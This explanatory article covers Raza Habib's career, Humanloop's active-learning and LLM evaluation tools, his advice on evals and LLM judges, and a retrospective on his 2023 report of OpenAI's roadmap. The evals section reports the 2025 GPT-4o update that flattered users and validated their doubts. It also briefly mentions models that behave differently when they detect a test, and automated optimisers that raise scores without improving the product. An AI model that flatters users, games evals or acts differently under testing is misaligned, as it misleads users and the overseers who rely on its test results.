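# Raza Habib on building with large language models, and his 2023 report of Sam Altman's plans for OpenAI

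## Who is Raza Habib, and how did Humanloop come to build tools for language models?

Raza Habib is a machine learning researcher and entrepreneur who co-founded Humanloop, a spinout of University College London (UCL). He ran it from 2020 until August 2025, when he and much of the team joined the AI company Anthropic. Humanloop sold software to companies that build products on large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks trained to predict text that can answer questions, write and code. *Raza Habib*, a biography by the conference organiser AI Engineer, lists the language-learning company Duolingo and the payroll company Gusto among Humanloop's customers.

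Engineers and product managers read Habib for his advice on making such products dependable. In May 2023 he reached a much wider audience with a blog post about what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said about the company's plans. He took it down within days at OpenAI's request. According to Plushcap's *Humanloop on HN*, the post drew 313 points on the forum Hacker News, more than any other Humanloop post since 2021.

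### From physics to machine learning

Habib studied natural sciences at Cambridge, mostly physics. He tried finance, found it zero-sum, and joined a small startup, where he did sales, business development and some data science. He read *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms*, a textbook by the physicist David MacKay, on the Tube to work. He said on the podcast of Alation, a data-software company, that he realised from the book that he could apply the maths he already knew to machines that see, read and act. He planned to do a master's degree and then start a company, but went on to do a doctorate at UCL.

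He started his doctorate in 2017 in probabilistic deep learning, which aims to give neural networks sound estimates of their own uncertainty. Part of his research was on sampling, which means drawing representative points from a complicated probability distribution. Standard methods move slowly in small steps or get stuck around one peak. In *Auxiliary Variational MCMC*, Habib and Barber (2019) trained a network to find a simpler shape underlying the distribution, so that a small step along it becomes a long jump in the original space. The other part of his research was on speech. In *Semi-Supervised Generative Modeling for Controllable Speech Synthesis*, Habib, Mariooryad and colleagues (2019) controlled the emotion and speaking rate of a synthetic voice with labels on only 30 minutes of recordings, 1% of the training data, although control over emotion was noticeably weaker than with more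 labels.

The speech work came out of an internship of almost a year at Google in California. Habib liked the people there but found the place too comfortable. During his doctorate he also worked a day or two a week as the founding engineer of Monolith AI, a friend's company that applied machine learning to physical engineering. Its first customer was the carmaker McLaren. In Latent Space's interview *Building the Foundation Model Ops Platform*, he described how McLaren's engineers would put a car in a wind tunnel, adjust the ride height at each of the four corners and measure every setting. Each run repeated much of what they had learned from the last. Monolith's system used the latest results to propose the experiments that would add the most information, and Habib later used nearly the same technique at Humanloop.

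After returning from Google, Habib looked for the smartest people he knew. They included Peter Hayes, who was in his research group at UCL, and Jordan Burgess, who had worked at Amazon and at Bloomsbury AI, a UCL spinout whose team joined Facebook. One of their side projects became Humanloop and won a place in the summer 2020 batch of Y Combinator, the American startup programme. Two UCL professors, David Barber (Habib's co-author on the sampling paper) and Emine Yilmaz, were also co-founders, and the university's Technology Fund invested early. Habib left his thesis unfinished until UCL warned him that he had about two months left to submit it. He submitted it partly because his grandfather had wanted to see him finish, and received his doctorate in 2022.

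### The cost of labels

The founders bet that computers had just become much better at language. With models such as BERT and ULMFiT, researchers had shown that a network could train on a large amount of unlabelled text and then adapt quickly to a particular task. This second step, called fine-tuning, trains the model further on chosen examples, which changes its internal numbers, or weights. Each example pairs an input with the right answer, such as a contract clause with its category.

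In 2020, fine-tuning a model well could take thousands of such pairs, and somebody had to write the answers. Companies could outsource the labelling of photographs fairly easily, but they needed lawyers to label contracts. In Software Engineering Daily's *SED 1161 Transcript* (2020), Habib also mentioned doctors and the tax accountants who sort expenses for large accountancy firms. At these professionals' hourly rates, the cost of labelling alone could end a project before anyone had trained a model.

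Humanloop's first product aimed to reduce that cost. Habib's running example was a company that wants to route its customer-support tickets. The staff upload their old tickets and label a small first batch by hand. The software trains a model on that batch, uses it to score each unlabelled ticket by how much a label would help, and shows the staff the highest-scoring tickets first. If the model has learned to recognise returns but does badly on late deliveries, the staff start to see tickets about late deliveries. They label those, the model updates, and the cycle repeats until the model is accurate enough. The company's own software can then send new tickets to the model through an API, the interface by which one program calls another, and get back a category and a confidence level. It can reply automatically when confidence is high and otherwise send the ticket to a person, whose label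 trains the model further.

Researchers call this active learning. The hard part is the score.

### Choosing the next example

The simplest score is entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probabilities. To calculate it, multiply each probability by its base-2 logarithm, add up the results and flip the sign: H = −Σ p log₂ p. Habib's example to Alation was a multiple-choice question on which the model puts 90% on answer A. Suppose the other three options get 5%, 3% and 2%. The four terms are about 0.14, 0.22, 0.15 and 0.11, so the entropy is about 0.62 bits. A model that puts 25% on each option has an entropy of 2 bits, the most possible with four options, so that question would be labeled first. Habib said the 90% case is probably not worth a label "unless the model is wrong on it", but the method misses that exception because a confidently wrong answer has low entropy and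 isn't sent to a person for labeling.

Entropy has another weakness, and this was the one Humanloop worked on. It gives the same score whether a model splits its probability evenly because it wasn't trained on anything like the example or because the example is ambiguous and two people would disagree about it. If the task is to sort tweets into positive and negative, a tweet in unfamiliar slang is worth paying someone to label. A label for "well, that was a day" would improve the model very little, because the tweet could go either way.

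To separate them, train more than one version of the model, each consistent with the labels so far, and look at whether the versions agree. The numbers here are again an illustration, with two versions and two possible labels:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Entropy of the averaged prediction | Average of the two entropies | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous tweet | 50/50 | 50/50 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
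| Unfamiliar tweet | 95/5 | 5/95 | 1 bit | 0.29 bits | 0.71 bits |

The two versions' average prediction is 50/50 for both tweets, so plain entropy cannot distinguish them. But on the unfamiliar tweet, the two versions make opposite predictions with near certainty, so one must be badly wrong, and a label would show which. The last column gives the mutual information between the label and the choice of version, which measures how much the label would reveal on average about which version to keep, and it is zero for the ambiguous tweet.

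Habib's doctorate was useful here, because doing this properly means keeping a probability distribution over the weights instead of a single best value for each. A language model of the time had millions or even billions of weights. Even storing the distribution can take too much memory, and the exact calculation involves inverting an enormous matrix, so Humanloop relied on approximations. Retraining a whole network could also take hours or days, too long for a lawyer to wait between batches. Habib told Software Engineering Daily that the software quickly updated a subset of the weights after each batch and ran the full retraining in the background, sometimes overnight. In *Why you should be using active learning to build ML*, he described the scoring as custom methods based on Bayesian deep learning, so the mutual-information formula above is the standard version of the idea and may differ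 from what the company ran.

### How much labelling did it save?

Habib told Alation that the product could get a customer to a trained model with "something like 80% less annotated data", which would mean 1,000 labels instead of 5,000. Earlier, UCLB's *Humanloop raises funding to teach AI to learn from humans faster* (2020), an announcement from the university's commercialisation company, said the product would need ten times less human training than existing systems, and Habib's post on active learning cited a tenfold reduction in labelling costs "in some cases". All of these claims come from a founder or a backer of the product.

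Humanloop's published test showed a smaller saving, about half the 80% figure. In *Measuring Active Learning performance in the real world*, Habib reported a trial with Black Swan Data, a company that analyses what consumers write online. Black Swan supplied posts that its staff had already labelled in random order. Humanloop then trained thousands of models on three classification problems, adding examples at random in one condition and by its own selection in the other. On the first problem, random selection levelled off at an F1 score of around 87% (F1 penalises both missed cases and false alarms). Humanloop's selection reached that score with 600 labels. Habib put the saving at "at least 40%" in one place and "as much as 40%" in another.

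Part of the gain came from a better balance between the two classes in the training data. One class was rare, and the software picked out examples of it more often than random sampling would have, so the models trained on a more even mix.

Independent research supports the direction of these claims more firmly than their size. In *Active learning for reducing labeling effort in text classification tasks*, Jacobs, Maillette de Buy Wenniger and colleagues (2021) found that choosing examples by uncertainty beat random choice with BERT, although the extra heuristics they proposed added nothing. *Fine-tuning BERT for Low-Resource Natural Language Understanding via Active Learning* (2020), the study closest to Humanloop's approach, reported that Bayesian approximations of uncertainty could help pick examples efficiently.

 

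How much active learning reduces the number of labels needed depends heavily on the model. In *LLM on a Budget* (2025), a random forest (a classifier made of many decision trees) reached 75% accuracy on one dataset with 2,200 actively chosen examples, at least 64% fewer than with random selection, which did not reach that accuracy even with all 6,150. In the same experiments, the practical benefits were smaller for transformers, the family of networks that includes BERT and today's LLMs, partly because getting trustworthy uncertainty estimates from them takes extra computing. Active learning is also difficult at the start of a project because, as Yuan, Lin and Boyd-Graber (2020) pointed out in *Cold-start Active Learning through Self-supervised Language Modeling*, a model trained on very few labels is too unstable for its confidence to be a useful guide.

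Habib argued that the academic literature understates the benefit because researchers test on clean, balanced datasets, while real data is noisy and lopsided and some examples cost far more to label than others. His argument has some merit, but Black Swan's posts were the kind of data he described, real commercial data with a rare class, and the saving there was still around 40%. An 80% saving is believable for a favourable dataset, but a typical customer should not have expected that much.

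### Programmatic, and the change of product

In *Four lessons from a year building tools for machine learning*, Habib wrote in 2021 that the team had started with active learning "but quickly learned that much more was needed". In April 2022 Humanloop presented Programmatic on Hacker News, a second labelling tool with the same purpose but a different method. An expert writes a few rules, and the software applies them across the whole dataset. A lawyer might write that any clause containing "governed by the laws of" is a governing-law clause. Such a rule is sometimes wrong, which is why the method is called "weak labelling", but it can label thousands of clauses in the time the lawyer would need to label a few.

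When Humanloop announced $2.6 million in seed funding on 28 July 2022, it focused on Programmatic. Index Ventures invested alongside Y Combinator, LocalGlobe and Albion, according to Tech.eu's *Index Ventures backs Humanloop with $2.6 million to help humans teach AI* (2022). By August 2025 Humanloop had raised a total of $7.91 million (AI Engineer, *Real ROI*), a modest sum for an AI company in those years.

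The case for labelling tools was already weakening by the time of that announcement. OpenAI had released GPT-3 in 2020, and developers could use it through an API, paying by the token, a unit of text that is often part of a word. They steered the model by sending it a prompt, which is text containing instructions and any information the task needs. If the prompt included a few worked examples, GPT-3 could often continue the pattern without fine-tuning. Habib saw that this would reduce the demand for labelled data, but he thought the model was still too hard to control for most practical uses.

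Habib changed his mind because of InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI described in early 2022. OpenAI had trained it further on demonstrations and human judgements of its answers until it followed plain instructions. The support-ticket company from 2020 could now skip most of the labelling and ask the model in a sentence to sort each ticket into returns, late deliveries or other. Habib told Alation that he and his co-founders concluded that, if models kept improving at that rate, nobody would need to annotate data anymore.

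Dropping the old product was still risky, because it had paying customers and was growing reasonably well. Habib estimated the market for a new one at three or four hundred companies worldwide. To test demand, the founders gave themselves two weeks to find ten paying customers for a tool that would help people write prompts and check how well they worked, and they found ten by the second day.

Those customers paid to become development partners, based on some designs and an initial idea. Ten is a small number, and Humanloop was approaching companies it already knew to be building on GPT-3. The customers also showed the founders how they were coping without such a tool, which may be better evidence of demand. Habib told Latent Space that they were combining spreadsheets, analytics dashboards and OpenAI's test page to keep track of their prompts.

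Habib's interviews differ slightly on the date of the switch. He told Alation that ChatGPT came out about four months afterwards, which suggests the end of July 2022, since OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. In September 2023 he told Latent Space that the switch was "a little over a year ago", which fits the same summer or slightly earlier. The Latent Space interviewer placed the search for customers in early 2021, and Habib did not correct this, but InstructGPT did not exist then. The funding announcement of 28 July 2022 still presented Humanloop as a labelling company, so either the company switched just afterwards or its publicity was out of date.

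The new product also had a different buyer. Humanloop had been selling to machine learning engineers, who knew the field and often preferred to build their own tools. Now it was selling to software engineers who cared mainly about the finished product. Many of them had never worked with a program that can give a different answer each time it runs.

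## How does Habib say AI products should be tested and made reliable?

Programmers usually test software by giving it a known input and checking that it returns the one correct output. Software built on an LLM can fail such a test while working well, because the model may word its answer differently on each run and many of its tasks have no single correct answer. In MLOps Community's *Product Metrics are LLM Evals* (2025), Habib gave the example of a meeting summary. A sales call needs a different kind of summary from other meetings, and even two salespeople may care about different parts of the same call.

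The engineers who build these products are often the wrong people to judge them. An engineer can check a currency conversion but may not know whether a suggested contract edit is good. Habib said that lawyers wrote many of the prompts at Filevine, a legal software company and Humanloop customer. Duolingo relied on language-learning experts, and Gusto had customer-support staff score the outputs.

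Prompts are also awkward to manage. A prompt determines what the program does, as code does, but it is written in prose that a lawyer can edit. If the prompt is stored in the code, a lawyer who wants to change one sentence has to wait for an engineer to edit the file and redeploy the application, and may then find that the change didn't help. Humanloop stored prompts outside the customer's code and kept a history of who had changed what. The customer's application fetched the current version when it ran.

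### The method

Habib advises building a crude version of the whole product as quickly as possible. In Humanloop's *The Contrarian's Guide to AI*, he traced this to a lesson from his supervisor, "implement the dumbest baseline first". It makes sense to use the strongest model available at this stage, because if it fails, the cause is probably the prompt or some missing information. The team can try cheaper models once it has tests to show what it would lose by switching.

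Next the team collects test cases and writes down what a good output must do. It uses these in evals, which are repeatable tests that score outputs against those criteria. Suppose the support-ticket company from 2020 now uses an LLM to draft replies. For a late delivery, the reply should refer to the right order, give the new date and not promise a refund the company doesn't offer. In *Why Your AI Product Needs Evals with Hamel Husain*, Habib recommended small, independent criteria like these. In *LLM Evals Done Right*, he warned against the "god metric", a single score meant to capture everything. If the refund check starts to fail, the team knows what to fix, whereas a fall in an overall quality score from 7.8 to 7.5 could have many causes.

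Customers often asked whether Humanloop came with ready-made evals for qualities such as conciseness or helpfulness. Habib told them it didn't, because generic evals would make their products worse. They didn't like the answer, since it meant a lot of work for them.

Nobody gets the criteria right at the start. In *Principles for Building Excellent AI Features*, Habib described writing a prompt for sales emails and noticing only after reading the drafts that none asked the recipient to do anything, so he added that requirement.

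The test cases have to resemble the product's real data, or the results can overstate how well the product works. Jason Liu, a machine learning consultant whom Habib interviewed for *The Contrarian's Guide to AI*, measured how often two search methods found the passage that answered a question. Both found it about 95% of the time in essays by the investor Paul Graham, but just over 60% of the time in bug reports and discussions from GitHub, the code-hosting site.

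Once the test cases and criteria are in place, the team changes one thing, such as the prompt's wording, the model or the documents supplied to it, and reruns the evals. Habib told Alation that prompt engineering often beats fine-tuning, so it makes sense to start with prompts. A person can edit a sentence and see the new scores within the hour, but fine-tuning requires training examples, and the team may have to repeat it when a better model comes out. Fine-tuning later can still save time and money. Liu had a model reason step by step to produce good answers, then fine-tuned on the answers alone so the new model could skip the reasoning.

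### Is the new prompt really better?

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. A team rewrites its prompt and the pass rate rises from 82% to 86%. On 100 test cases that is four more passes. If the two pass rates came from separate samples, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.82 × 0.18 / 100 + 0.86 × 0.14 / 100) ≈ 0.052

or about 5 points. The gain is smaller than that, so luck could easily explain it. On 1,000 cases the standard error falls to about 1.6 points and the same gain is about 2.4 standard errors, which luck would rarely produce.

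The team can do better than this, because it ran both prompts on the same cases. Most cases pass both times or fail both times, and only those whose result changed help show which prompt is better. If the new prompt fixed 50 of the 1,000 cases and broke 10, the standard error is about 0.8 points, and the gain of 4 points is more than five standard errors. If it fixed five of 100 cases and broke one, the evidence is still weak, because six tosses of a fair coin give five or more heads about 11% of the time.

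If a team tests twenty prompts on the same 100 cases and keeps the one with the highest score, it is partly selecting for luck. The standard remedy is a held-out set of test cases, which nobody looks at while editing the prompts and the team uses only to check its final choice. Habib said that people without a background in statistics may not think of this, or of running each case several times and averaging the results. He suggested that a team of engineers, product managers and subject experts include perhaps one data scientist.

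### After release

Lorilyn McCue, the product manager for AI at the email company Superhuman, told Habib that her team releases a feature first to the AI team, then to the whole company, then to a small group of customers and then to a larger one. Each group finds failures that the team didn't foresee, and these become new test cases. For example, one early version wrote replies to a colleague's farewell email. When other colleagues had already replied with good wishes, it sometimes thanked one of them for saying goodbye. McCue's team also raises the required pass rate as the audience grows, from 80% to 90% to 95%, and she doubted that the rate ever goes higher.

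Once a product was in use, Humanloop's software recorded each input, output and intermediate step, and could score them automatically. A product manager could pull up the worst-scoring cases and look for a cause. Habib said that companies could use this record for governance as well as for improving the product. The EU's AI Act requires automatic logs and technical documentation for high-risk systems, so a company that already keeps such records for engineering reasons has done some of the work needed to comply.

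### Letting a model do the marking

Code can check criteria that need no judgement. Hamel Husain, a consultant who helps companies build AI products, told Habib about a real-estate assistant that sometimes put a user's internal ID number in its messages, which a line of code can catch. Code can't tell whether an email sounds rude, and paying a lawyer to read every output would be far too expensive.

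Habib proposes using an LLM-as-judge, a language model that scores outputs, and holding it to the standard set by experts' marks. A lawyer, for example, reads a batch of outputs, marks each one pass or fail and writes down why. The team puts the lawyer's reasons and some of the marked examples into a prompt for the judge. It then compares the judge's marks with the lawyer's, looks at the disagreements, edits the prompt and tries again. Husain said this usually takes three or four rounds and perhaps a few hundred labelled examples. The method resembles Humanloop's work on active learning, which also had to get a lot from a small amount of expert time.

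The agreement rate can be misleading. If the lawyer passes 90 of 100 outputs, a judge that passes everything agrees with the lawyer 90% of the time but catches none of the failures. The team should therefore check separately how many of the outputs the lawyer rejected were also rejected by the judge.

Husain also said that, as the rounds go on, the expert comes to accept that the task is hard and that the judge's marks are reasonable. He seemed to regard this as a benefit, and sometimes the expert will be right to change their mind. But agreement can then rise without the judge getting any better, so a careful team would have the expert mark a fresh batch without seeing the judge's marks.

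Shi and colleagues, in *Judging the Judges* (2025), found that when an LLM judge compares two answers of similar quality, its choice can depend on which answer comes first. Habib's pass/fail marking mostly avoids this, because the judge reads one output at a time. Li and colleagues, in *Preference Leakage* (2025), found that judges favoured models trained on text written by the judge model or a closely related one. Pass/fail marking does less to prevent this. A company that uses one developer's models for both the product and the judge could have a similar problem, and only comparing the judge's marks with human marks would reveal it.

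Liu, one of Habib's interviewees, preferred human experts or simple pass/fail checks in code to an LLM judge, partly for speed. He said scoring 200 examples with an LLM judge might take 40 minutes, while a team could test a small change to its search system in a few minutes.

### What happened at Filevine

Habib's most prominent example in the MLOps Community interview was Filevine, whose system for extracting information from documents rose from just over 50% accuracy to above 90%. He said this "would have been impossible" without the constant feedback from evals. He also credited Filevine with about six new AI products in a year and a half, which he thought were bringing in tens of millions of dollars.

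This is a vendor's account of its customer, although Filevine's vice-president of data science, Brianna Connelly, presented alongside Habib in MLOps Community's *Eval Driven Development* (2025). A rise of about 40 points is much too large to be noise on any reasonable number of test cases. It is less clear how much of the rise came from the evals. Filevine's lawyers spent many hours on the prompts, and models were improving quickly in those years, so some of the gain might have come anyway. Still, the team needed some way to measure accuracy to know which changes to keep, and this weaker version of Habib's claim is believable.

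Habib also said that one company, which he wouldn't name, was saving around $30 million a year on customer support.

### Are the best evals the same as product metrics?

Habib told MLOps Community that "the best evals are the same as product metrics". He meant that a team would ideally measure whether users got what they wanted. It can't do that before release, so it uses evals instead, and good evals should predict what users will do.

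After release, a company can judge the product's output by how users respond to it. Users can click thumbs up or thumbs down, but few do, and those who do tend to be either delighted or annoyed. Edits are more useful. If a lawyer accepts a suggested clause after changing two words, the company learns that the suggestion was nearly right and what the right version was. A company can also check whether the user took the natural next step, such as sending the drafted email.

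Habib's list of what to measure has a weakness. It includes both whether users achieved their goal and whether they liked the result, but users can like a result that doesn't help them achieve their goal. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which, together with other changes, weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. The automated evals looked good, and the users who tried the new version in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no eval for flattery at this stage and went ahead with the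 release.

OpenAI was training a model on the ratings, while Humanloop's customers mostly used them to find problems. But a team that keeps whichever prompt gets the most thumbs up is also selecting for approval, though more slowly. Liu had raised a related worry with Habib, that usage feedback may not match what is good for the business. Habib replied that his experience with LLMs had been more positive, because the people building these products tend to be close to the customer.

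His own method provides a better answer than that reply, because the lawyer's pass/fail marks don't depend on whether the user was pleased. A team that tracks both would see user approval rise while the lawyer's marks fell. OpenAI's testers gave it a similar warning, but it gave more weight to the numbers. The claim that evals and product metrics are the same therefore goes too far, since the expert's criteria are most valuable when they give a different result from user approval.

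None of these evals measures whether a model is dangerous. A legal assistant could pass every test that Filevine's lawyers wrote and still run on a model that would help someone plan a cyberattack, or that behaves differently when it detects a test. Checking for these risks requires different tests, which the model's developer or an outside evaluator usually runs.

### Agents, automation and "hallucination"

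Agents, which carry out a task over many steps and choose their own actions, are harder to test than a single prompt. Small error rates add up: if each step works 95% of the time and the agent can't recover from a mistake, a ten-step task succeeds only about 60% of the time. Habib pointed to two other difficulties: an agent can take too many paths for a set of test cases to cover, and it deals with people and other software, so the team has to build stand-ins for both. To test an agent that books travel, for example, the team needs a simulated customer who answers its questions and a fake airline website that won't charge anyone.

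In June 2025 Habib was preparing a tool to automate much of his method. The customer would supply test cases, evals and a first version that worked perhaps 80% of the time. An AI system would read the failures, change the prompt or another part of the product, rerun the evals and repeat. Habib said his heaviest users spent around ten hours a week on this work and the tool could take over a large fraction of it. He also said it outperformed the best published methods he could find, but he gave no figures. Husain wrote on hamel.dev that Anthropic has since released commands for its coding tool, Claude Code, that build evals and use them to improve an application. Automation makes the quality of the evals more important, because a system that tries hundreds of changes is more likely than a person to find one that raises the scores without improving the product.

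Habib dislikes the word "hallucination", though he had used it himself when talking to Husain. He told MLOps Community that it implies some intent on the model's part and that he could rarely get anyone to explain how it differs from a wrong answer. He would rather say that the model was factually inaccurate. But that phrase doesn't cover a summary that includes a true fact missing from the document. Such a summary is accurate but still bad, and it needs a different fix from a summary of a document that was itself wrong. "Unsupported by the source" would describe it without implying anything about the model's mind.

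### High Agency

Habib collected other people's methods on *High Agency*, a podcast he launched in June 2024. In *Welcome to the High Agency podcast!* (2024), he promised weekly interviews with leaders of companies that had "already succeeded with AI in production". He had released 34 episodes by 20 May 2025, the date of the latest one listed.

The guests agreed on much, especially on reading real outputs before buying tools, but they disagreed on some points. Shawn Wang, known as swyx, who hosts the Latent Space podcast, joined the episode with Husain and was surprised by the estimate of three or four rounds. He had been correcting his AI-written newsletter for nine months and had fully agreed with its choice of stories for the first time that day. Habib pointed out that swyx was judging the whole newsletter at once, a much more open-ended task than Habib would set for an eval. The task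 was to pick about 10 stories from 400 candidates, a choice that is hard to break into small pass/fail criteria.

Liu wanted teams to stick to basics. He banned engineers from using adjectives such as "better" without a number, and said he would bet against agents if he could. Logan Kilpatrick, who had moved from OpenAI to Google, expected the companies that staked everything on AI to win. In *What is beyond OpenAI?*, he also told Habib that the next big leap would come from the systems people build around models. Habib agreed that this infrastructure was necessary and said Humanloop was building it for that reason. A year later, Habib told MLOps Community that customers were only then starting to deploy agents in earnest, so Liu's caution was reasonable for 2024 but soon became outdated.

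Habib chose his guests for their success, which limits what listeners can learn from them. Companies that failed may have run evals and consulted experts just as carefully. Some guests were also Humanloop customers, including Gusto and the contract-software company Ironclad. His conference talk the same year also drew on failed projects, according to AI Engineer's *Getting LLM Applications from Experiments to Real Returns* (2024). On the podcast, he asked almost every guest whether AI was overhyped or underhyped, and those closest to building with it nearly always said underhyped. Habib found this interesting but acknowledged that people who disagreed probably wouldn't be working on it.

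## What did Habib report about OpenAI's plans in 2023, and how did the roadmap hold up?

In the week of 22 May 2023, during a tour of Europe, Sam Altman met Habib and about 20 other developers in London to discuss OpenAI's APIs and product plans. Habib published his notes on the meeting as *OpenAI's plans according to Sam Altman* (2023), a post he withdrew that year. The notes paraphrase Altman under six headings and quote only a few words, so they give Habib's understanding of what Altman meant rather than his exact wording. Some early readers took the post for a one-to-one interview, as did Weights & Biases' *OpenAI Updates*.

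The post was on Hacker News by 31 May and gone by 2 June. The next day, according to Plushcap, a second thread about its removal drew 262 points. Habib replaced the text with a notice and told a reporter that OpenAI had messaged him to say it had meant the session to be off the record, and had apologised for not making that clear. He said he took the post down because his company and OpenAI were close partners. Nothing in his explanation suggests that OpenAI found the notes inaccurate.

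Readwise, a service for saving articles, has a full copy of the post. The copy is probably genuine, because its first paragraph matches the one Habib left on Humanloop's site above the notice, and its passage on chips matches the one Parekh quoted in *OpenAI "is heavily GPU limited at present"*. Kahn (2023) paraphrased the post for Fortune in *A blog post detailed a Sam Altman freakout*, and his account agrees with the copy except on two points, the promise not to compete and the future size of models. Both points affect how well the post held up.

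No other developer from the London meeting seems to have published an account, but Altman gave similar answers elsewhere in Europe. Wisepunk's *Meeting Sam Altman at OpenAi Developer Round Table* (2023) describes a meeting with 30 developers in Madrid, where speed came first on the roadmap, as it did in London. In Paris on 26 May, a student asked for a free version of ChatGPT, and Altman replied, "Right now we cannot nearly serve the people who want it" (transcript in adnanelhb, *A conversation with OpenAI's CEO Sam Altman*, 2023).

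### What the chip shortage held back

OpenAI was short of GPUs, the chips that companies use to train and run large models. The developers' biggest complaint was that the API was slow and unreliable. Altman reportedly blamed the shortage for most of this, and for delays to three things the developers wanted.

They wanted longer context windows. A context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can take into account at once. Most GPT-4 customers had about 8,000. OpenAI had announced a 32,000-token version in March, but few people could use it.

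Long inputs are difficult because of attention, the part of the model that relates each token to the others. Its computation grows with the square of the input's length, so four times as many tokens means 16 times as many pairs, and going from 8,000 tokens to a million means about 15,600 times as many. The rest of the model's computation grows only in proportion to the length, so the total rises more slowly at first, but attention eventually makes up most of it. Long inputs also fill the chips' memory with intermediate results, so the chips can serve fewer customers at once. Habib reported that windows of 100,000 to a million tokens seemed plausible that year, and that anything longer would need a research breakthrough.

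Fine-tuning was scarce for a different reason. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every weight, so each customer needs a separate full-size model running on its own chips. A method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction to them, so many customers can share one copy of the original model. In GPT-3, a typical table of weights has 12,288 rows and columns, or about 151 million numbers. LoRA can represent the correction as the product of two thin tables, one 12,288 by 8 and the other 8 by 12,288, which together hold about 197,000 numbers, 768 times fewer. According to Habib, OpenAI wasn't using such methods yet.

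The last was dedicated capacity, a private copy of the model for one customer. It cost at least $100,000 upfront, and even customers willing to pay that had to compete for the same chips.

### The roadmap, item by item

Habib's notes include both dated forecasts, which turn out right or wrong, and statements of intention. A sincere intention can still change, so it's fairer to judge those statements by whether OpenAI acted on them and for how long.

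| Reported in May 2023 | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper and faster GPT-4 in 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023: input price down from $30 to $10 per million tokens. GPT-4o, May 2024: $5, and twice as fast | Right |
| Context windows of 100,000 to 1 million tokens, plausibly in 2023 | 128,000 in November 2023; 1 million in April 2025 | Right at the low end, late at the high end |
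| Fine-tuning for the latest models in 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo in August 2023; GPT-4o in August 2024 | Partly right, and OpenAI is now closing the service |
| An API that remembers the conversation, in 2023 | Assistants API in November 2023; Responses API in March 2025 | Right, but customers still pay for the history |
| Image input for all developers in 2024 | Preview in November 2023; full release in April 2024 | Right |
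| No plugins in the API any time soon | OpenAI shut plugins down in April 2024 | Right |
| No products beyond ChatGPT | Sora, Atlas and developer tools | Not kept |
| OpenAI considering open-sourcing GPT-3 | Never released; two other open models in August 2025 | No promise to break |
| Models two or three times larger each year | OpenAI doesn't publish the sizes | Unknown |

OpenAI announced much of this at its first developer conference, on 6 November 2023. E2B (2023), a company that sells tools for AI agents, listed GPT-4 Turbo and the Assistants API among the main announcements and noted predictions that the event would kill many AI startups.

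The price forecast also held up well over a longer period. According to second-hand notes from a developer round table in Seoul that June, OpenAI thought it could make GPT-4 ten times cheaper within six to twelve months. By May 2024, OpenAI's newest model of that class cost a sixth of GPT-4's original input price, and by August it cost a twelfth. The cuts have continued. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records an 80% price cut for GPT-5.6 Luna, one of its smaller models, on 30 July 2026.

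OpenAI took longer to reach a million tokens than Habib's notes suggested. Its competitor Anthropic had announced 100,000-token context windows just before the London meeting. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 reached a million in April 2025. The company's new flagship models in spring 2026, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, had the same window, which Altman had reportedly described as the limit without a breakthrough.

The API that remembers conversations, released as the Assistants API, solved only part of the developers' problem. In 2023, a developer's software had to resend the whole conversation with every new message. If each exchange adds 500 tokens, the request after 20 exchanges carries 10,000 tokens of history, and the developer has paid for 105,000 tokens of history in all, including that request. The Assistants API stored the conversation on OpenAI's side, so developers no longer had to resend it, but the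 model still had to process the history each time and OpenAI still charged for it. In October 2024 OpenAI began giving a discount on text it had processed recently, initially 50%. It scheduled the Assistants API's shutdown for 26 August 2026, less than three years after its release, and told customers in an email reproduced in *Deprecation Notice* that the Responses API could now do everything the Assistants API did.

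Fine-tuning has fared worse. OpenAI stopped accepting new fine-tuning customers on 7 May 2026, and from 6 January 2027 even active customers won't be able to train new versions. Existing fine-tuned models will work until OpenAI retires their base models. A team that followed Habib's advice to try prompts before fine-tuning has less to rebuild.

Plugins let ChatGPT use other companies' software, for example to search for flights. Habib reported that, apart from web browsing, they lacked product-market fit, meaning too few people wanted them. According to Altman, developers thought they wanted their apps inside ChatGPT but really wanted ChatGPT inside their apps. Within weeks OpenAI gave them something close to that with function calling, which lets a model request an action from the developer's own software. Altman was right about the plugins of 2023, but OpenAI evidently didn't treat his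 explanation as a permanent rule, since it introduced apps inside ChatGPT again in October 2025.

### Did OpenAI keep out of its customers' way?

Several developers at the meeting were nervous about building on OpenAI's models because OpenAI might release competing products. Habib's notes record an assurance that OpenAI "would not release more products beyond ChatGPT". Altman said that great platform companies tend to have one killer app, and that running ChatGPT would help OpenAI improve its API by making the company a customer of it. He wanted ChatGPT to become a very capable assistant for work, and said OpenAI would leave many other uses alone. Kahn's version of the assurance is narrower, covering only consumer products.

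OpenAI didn't keep to either version. It launched Sora, a video app, in September 2025 and Atlas, a web browser, the next month. *The August 2026 Deprecation Wave* (Vaughan, 2026) gives 9 August 2026 as the date Atlas ends as a separate browser, with ChatGPT's own browsing features replacing it. *OpenAI API Shutdown Dates 2026* (2026) lists the Sora 2 models for removal from the API that September. But this would be little help to a startup that had already lost its customers to one of these products.

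The exception for ChatGPT was also much bigger than it sounded. Some of the first companies to build on GPT-3 sold help with marketing copy, and ChatGPT could do much of that on its own. OpenAI now includes its coding agent, Codex, in ChatGPT subscriptions, so one could argue that Codex isn't a separate product, but customers that sell coding tools still have to compete with it. In June 2025, Habib told MLOps Community that the model makers were "very clearly entering the game of competing directly on coding tools".

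OpenAI even entered Humanloop's market, building services for running evals and storing prompts, two of the main things Humanloop sold. It set 30 November 2026 as the closing date for both and advised customers to move their prompts back into their code and their evals to another tool, Promptfoo.

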